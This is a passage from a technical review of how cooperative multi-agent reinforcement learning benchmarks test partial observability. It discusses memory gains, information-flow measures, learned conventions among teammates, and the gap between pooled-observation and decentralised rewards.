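| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, original | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
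| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

The measure of dependence on the past exceeded its baseline in all 37 scenarios, but memory significantly raised the reward in only 16 (43%). The particle environments were the only suite in which every scenario passed all four tests. Tessera and colleagues conclude that agents can often succeed on popular benchmarks without reasoning about hidden states and teammates' information.

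### The speaker and listener beside their neighbours

The three particle tasks differ mainly in who knows what, so they are a useful check on the measures.

| Task | Information and messages | Gain in reward from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker-listener | Only the speaker knows the goal; three possible messages | 14.8 |
| Simple Reference | Each agent knows the other's goal; ten possible messages | 6.5 |
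| Simple Spread | Agents must cover different landmarks without messages | 2.5 |

Influence over time was strongest between the speaker and the listener, at more than 0.15. It was about 0.12 in Simple Spread and low in Simple Reference, where the wider channel makes the goals available at every step. Tessera and colleagues infer that information bottlenecks largely determine how agents coordinate.

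The benefit of memory is harder to explain this way. Three messages are enough to identify three landmarks, and the speaker can repeat the correct message at every step, so a listener that has learned the code needs almost no memory. Memory may have produced the gain of 14.8 by making the task easier to learn, even if the best policy does not depend on it.

Private information flow was highest in Simple Spread, although agents in that task can see the landmarks and one another. It was lower in the speaker-listener task, where success depends on one agent's private knowledge. Once the speaker has sent a clear message, the listener's history contains the goal, so the speaker's knowledge no longer helps predict the listener's actions.

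The difficulty is more general. An agent in a decentralised team chooses its action from its own history and perhaps some random numbers of its own. Given that history, nothing a teammate has seen can improve a prediction of the action, so

$$I(h_j; A_i \mid h_i) = 0$$

for every decentralised policy without shared randomness, in every task. The positive readings must therefore come from errors in estimation. Shuffling does not remove these errors, because it also breaks the link between an agent's action and its own observation, which is the link the estimator has to account for.

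The results for agents without memory indicate the size of these errors. These agents act only on the current observation, so their dependence on the past is exactly zero. Yet on the SMAX map 3s5z, the estimate for IPPO agents without memory was 0.07, higher than the 0.05 for MAPPO agents with memory. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators are biased in small samples and advise caution in borderline cases.

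This weakens what they infer from the private-information results. They treat the rise from one in five Overcooked layouts to nine in eleven as confirming the measure, because the designers of the second version deliberately hid information. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) limited how far the cooks can see and made the recipe change, with an indicator that not every cook can see. The readings may reflect some effect of the redesign, but they do not measure how much information an agent lacks. The equal pass rate of two-thirds for the old and new SMAX maps is also not good evidence that the redesign of SMAC failed to add private information.

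An auditor could instead train an expert policy for each scenario on the agents' pooled observations and apply the same formula to the expert's actions. This would identify insufficient local observations, but not measure how much reward the agents lose because of them.

### What the memory results show

The memory test has a firmer basis because it compares rewards, but those rewards come from trained agents, and memory can make training harder. On one original Overcooked layout, agents with memory received 220 less reward than agents without it, and on a MaBrax task with a four-legged robot they received 1,028 less. An agent can ignore its memory, so the best policy with memory is at least as good as the best policy without it. The lower rewards must therefore come from difficulty in learning, which could also hide a benefit of memory in scenarios where the two kinds of agent scored about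 the same.

Hanabi is the task most likely to contain the problem, because players have to work out their own cards from hints, and the reason for a hint often depends on what happened earlier. But memory raised the score by only 0.28 points out of 25, which was not significant. Tessera and colleagues say the two algorithms failed to make good use of memory in this task.

A gain from memory does not show that agents need information from their teammates either, since even an agent alone in the tiger's corridor has to remember what it heard. Memory raised the reward on all nine original SMAC maps in SMAX, including 3s5z, where StarCraft agents given only the time step had done as well as agents given observations. Memory may have helped by letting agents keep track of time, although SMAX and StarCraft are not identical simulators.

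### Conventions that make observations unnecessary

Agents that train together can also avoid the need for information by becoming predictable. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a four-agent prediction game. At each step, every agent chooses an action and predicts what the other three will choose, but it sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours. The shared reward depends on how many predictions are correct.

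Some agents were blind: they received no observations, not even the time step or their own past actions. After training, the researchers replaced two of the four agents with fixed ones. Each fixed agent repeated an action for several steps and then moved to the next, as in 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 0, and started each episode at a random point in its cycle.

| Type of agent | Score with the original team | Score with two fixed partners |
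|---|---|---|
| Observations and memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Observations, no memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, no memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents could score about 9 because the team had settled on a convention in which each agent kept to a familiar pattern of actions that its partners could predict without observations. The agents with observations had learned much the same convention. Their actions depended very little on what they saw, and they did about as badly as the blind agents when their partners changed.

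A different experiment shows that the networks could do more. When new agents trained alongside two fixed partners from the start, those with memory learned to recognise and predict the cycles. Agents without memory did worse, and blind agents could not predict the partners because the random starting points made it impossible to agree on a pattern in advance.

A team can do poorly with new partners even if it did not rely on a convention. Gessler and colleagues describe a game in which Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Every button lights an odd- or even-numbered bulb depending on the animal, so Bob can always tell which animal she saw. Pairs that trained separately still failed when the researchers mixed them, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs that his own partner used.

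Unfamiliar situations also caused much of the difficulty in the original Overcooked. On the Forced Coordination layout, agents scored 199 with their own partners and 138 with partners from other training runs. When training started from a wider range of situations, they scored 200 and 193. Unfamiliar situations could also account for part of the fall in the prediction game, but they cannot explain why blind agents did so well beforehand.

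The need for memory can likewise depend on the partners. In the audit, agents always played with the partners they had trained with, and memory brought no gain on any original Overcooked layout. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), agents with a restricted view of the kitchen had to work with new partners. Agents with memory that had trained with partners of varying ability delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for agents trained with a single partner and 1.08 for agents without memory. In this version of the task, the partner's ability is also hidden from the agent.

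A convention is a legitimate solution for a team that will always work together. If it earns the highest possible reward, the team loses no reward by having its observations divided among the agents. Tessera and colleagues describe conventions as shortcuts and criticise benchmarks for allowing them. That criticism applies when researchers treat a high score as evidence that agents can infer hidden facts or adapt to unfamiliar teammates.

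### What equal scores leave open

When a restricted agent scores close to the maximum on a task, the value gap on that task is small. If agents that see only the time step win nearly all their battles on a map, for example, the gap there is close to zero, because no team can win more than 100%. The blind agents in the prediction game scored near 10, which was close to the maximum, so any gap in that game is also small.

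If both kinds of agent score the same but well below the maximum, both may have stopped short of the best policy, so the same conclusion does not follow. This seems to have happened in Overcooked V2. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026), language models wrote policies as programs and improved them by watching the programs play. Each program saw only its own observations and kept its own memory. When playing with the partners they were written with, the best programs outscored all four reinforcement learning methods in the comparison on four of six layouts. On one layout, a program by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231, while the best reinforcement learning method scored 194.

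The audit had found no significant gain from memory on any of those six layouts. But the programs' higher scores show that trained agents can earn much less reward than is possible on such layouts, so memory could still be useful there. Chirra and colleagues did not test how much of the programs' advantage came from memory.

Teams with equal scores may behave differently. Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) found in *Coordination Matters* that, when agents had to divide up jobs, penalising them for choosing the same job as a teammate changed how they coordinated but had little effect on the reward they earned from the task.

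### What a known value gap would add

The four tests in the audit can give identical results for tasks with very different value gaps. Suppose two agents each see a fresh random bit at every step and name it. This policy is perfect if the reward is for naming one's own bit. In the guessing game, it is the best the team can do, but it gets half the reward of the pooled-observation expert. Memory brings no gain in either task, and the other three measures are exactly zero in both, because the agents see and do the same things in each task.

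To tell such tasks apart, a benchmark needs two reference values: the reward of the best pooled-observation expert and that of the best decentralised team. In the three-step tiger problem, these are 13.0 and 5.2. A team that earns 3 falls 10 short of the expert, losing 7.8 because its observations are divided and 2.2 because it learned badly. Without the second value, nobody could tell how much of the shortfall better training might recover. The maintenance benchmark of Bhustali and colleagues has a near-optimal central reference but no decentralised one, so it cannot separate the two losses.

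Comparing agents trained with more and less information is a less demanding substitute. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons to select single-agent tasks. Its version of Battleship has three levels of information: the result of the last shot, a record of every shot so far, and the positions of the ships. Memory can make up for seeing only the last result instead of the full record, but it usually can't make up for not seeing the ships.

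Comparing agents that have partial observations with agents that see the full state can also be misleading. In several simulated-robot tasks, agents with memory and partial observations outperformed agents without memory that saw the full state. More information cannot lower the best achievable reward, so the type of network must have affected how well the agents learned.

Another approach is to prove what a task requires. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) does this in a grid world where agents must reach exits, and an agent of the right colour can block a laser so that others can pass. A program checks whether every winning plan of up to a given length needs one agent to help another. Trained teams succeeded up to 78.8% of the time on new layouts that they could solve without helping each other, but at most 0.4% of the time on layouts that required help.

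Molinghen and colleagues point out that a team may show little cooperation either because the task did not require it or because the team failed to cooperate. Their certificate rules out the first explanation. It does not measure the value gap, because a central controller that saw everything would also have to move one agent in front of the laser.

The worst-case hardness of planning makes it unlikely that anyone will calculate the exact decentralised optimum for tasks as large as a StarCraft battle. Upper and lower bounds on that optimum, like those available for the 100-step tiger problem, would still limit how much of a team's shortfall could be due to missing information. A designer could also build a small game with a known gap into a larger task. If two robots had to win the guessing game to open a pair of doors, their chance of success at the first attempt could not exceed one half,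 however well they had learned to reach the doors.
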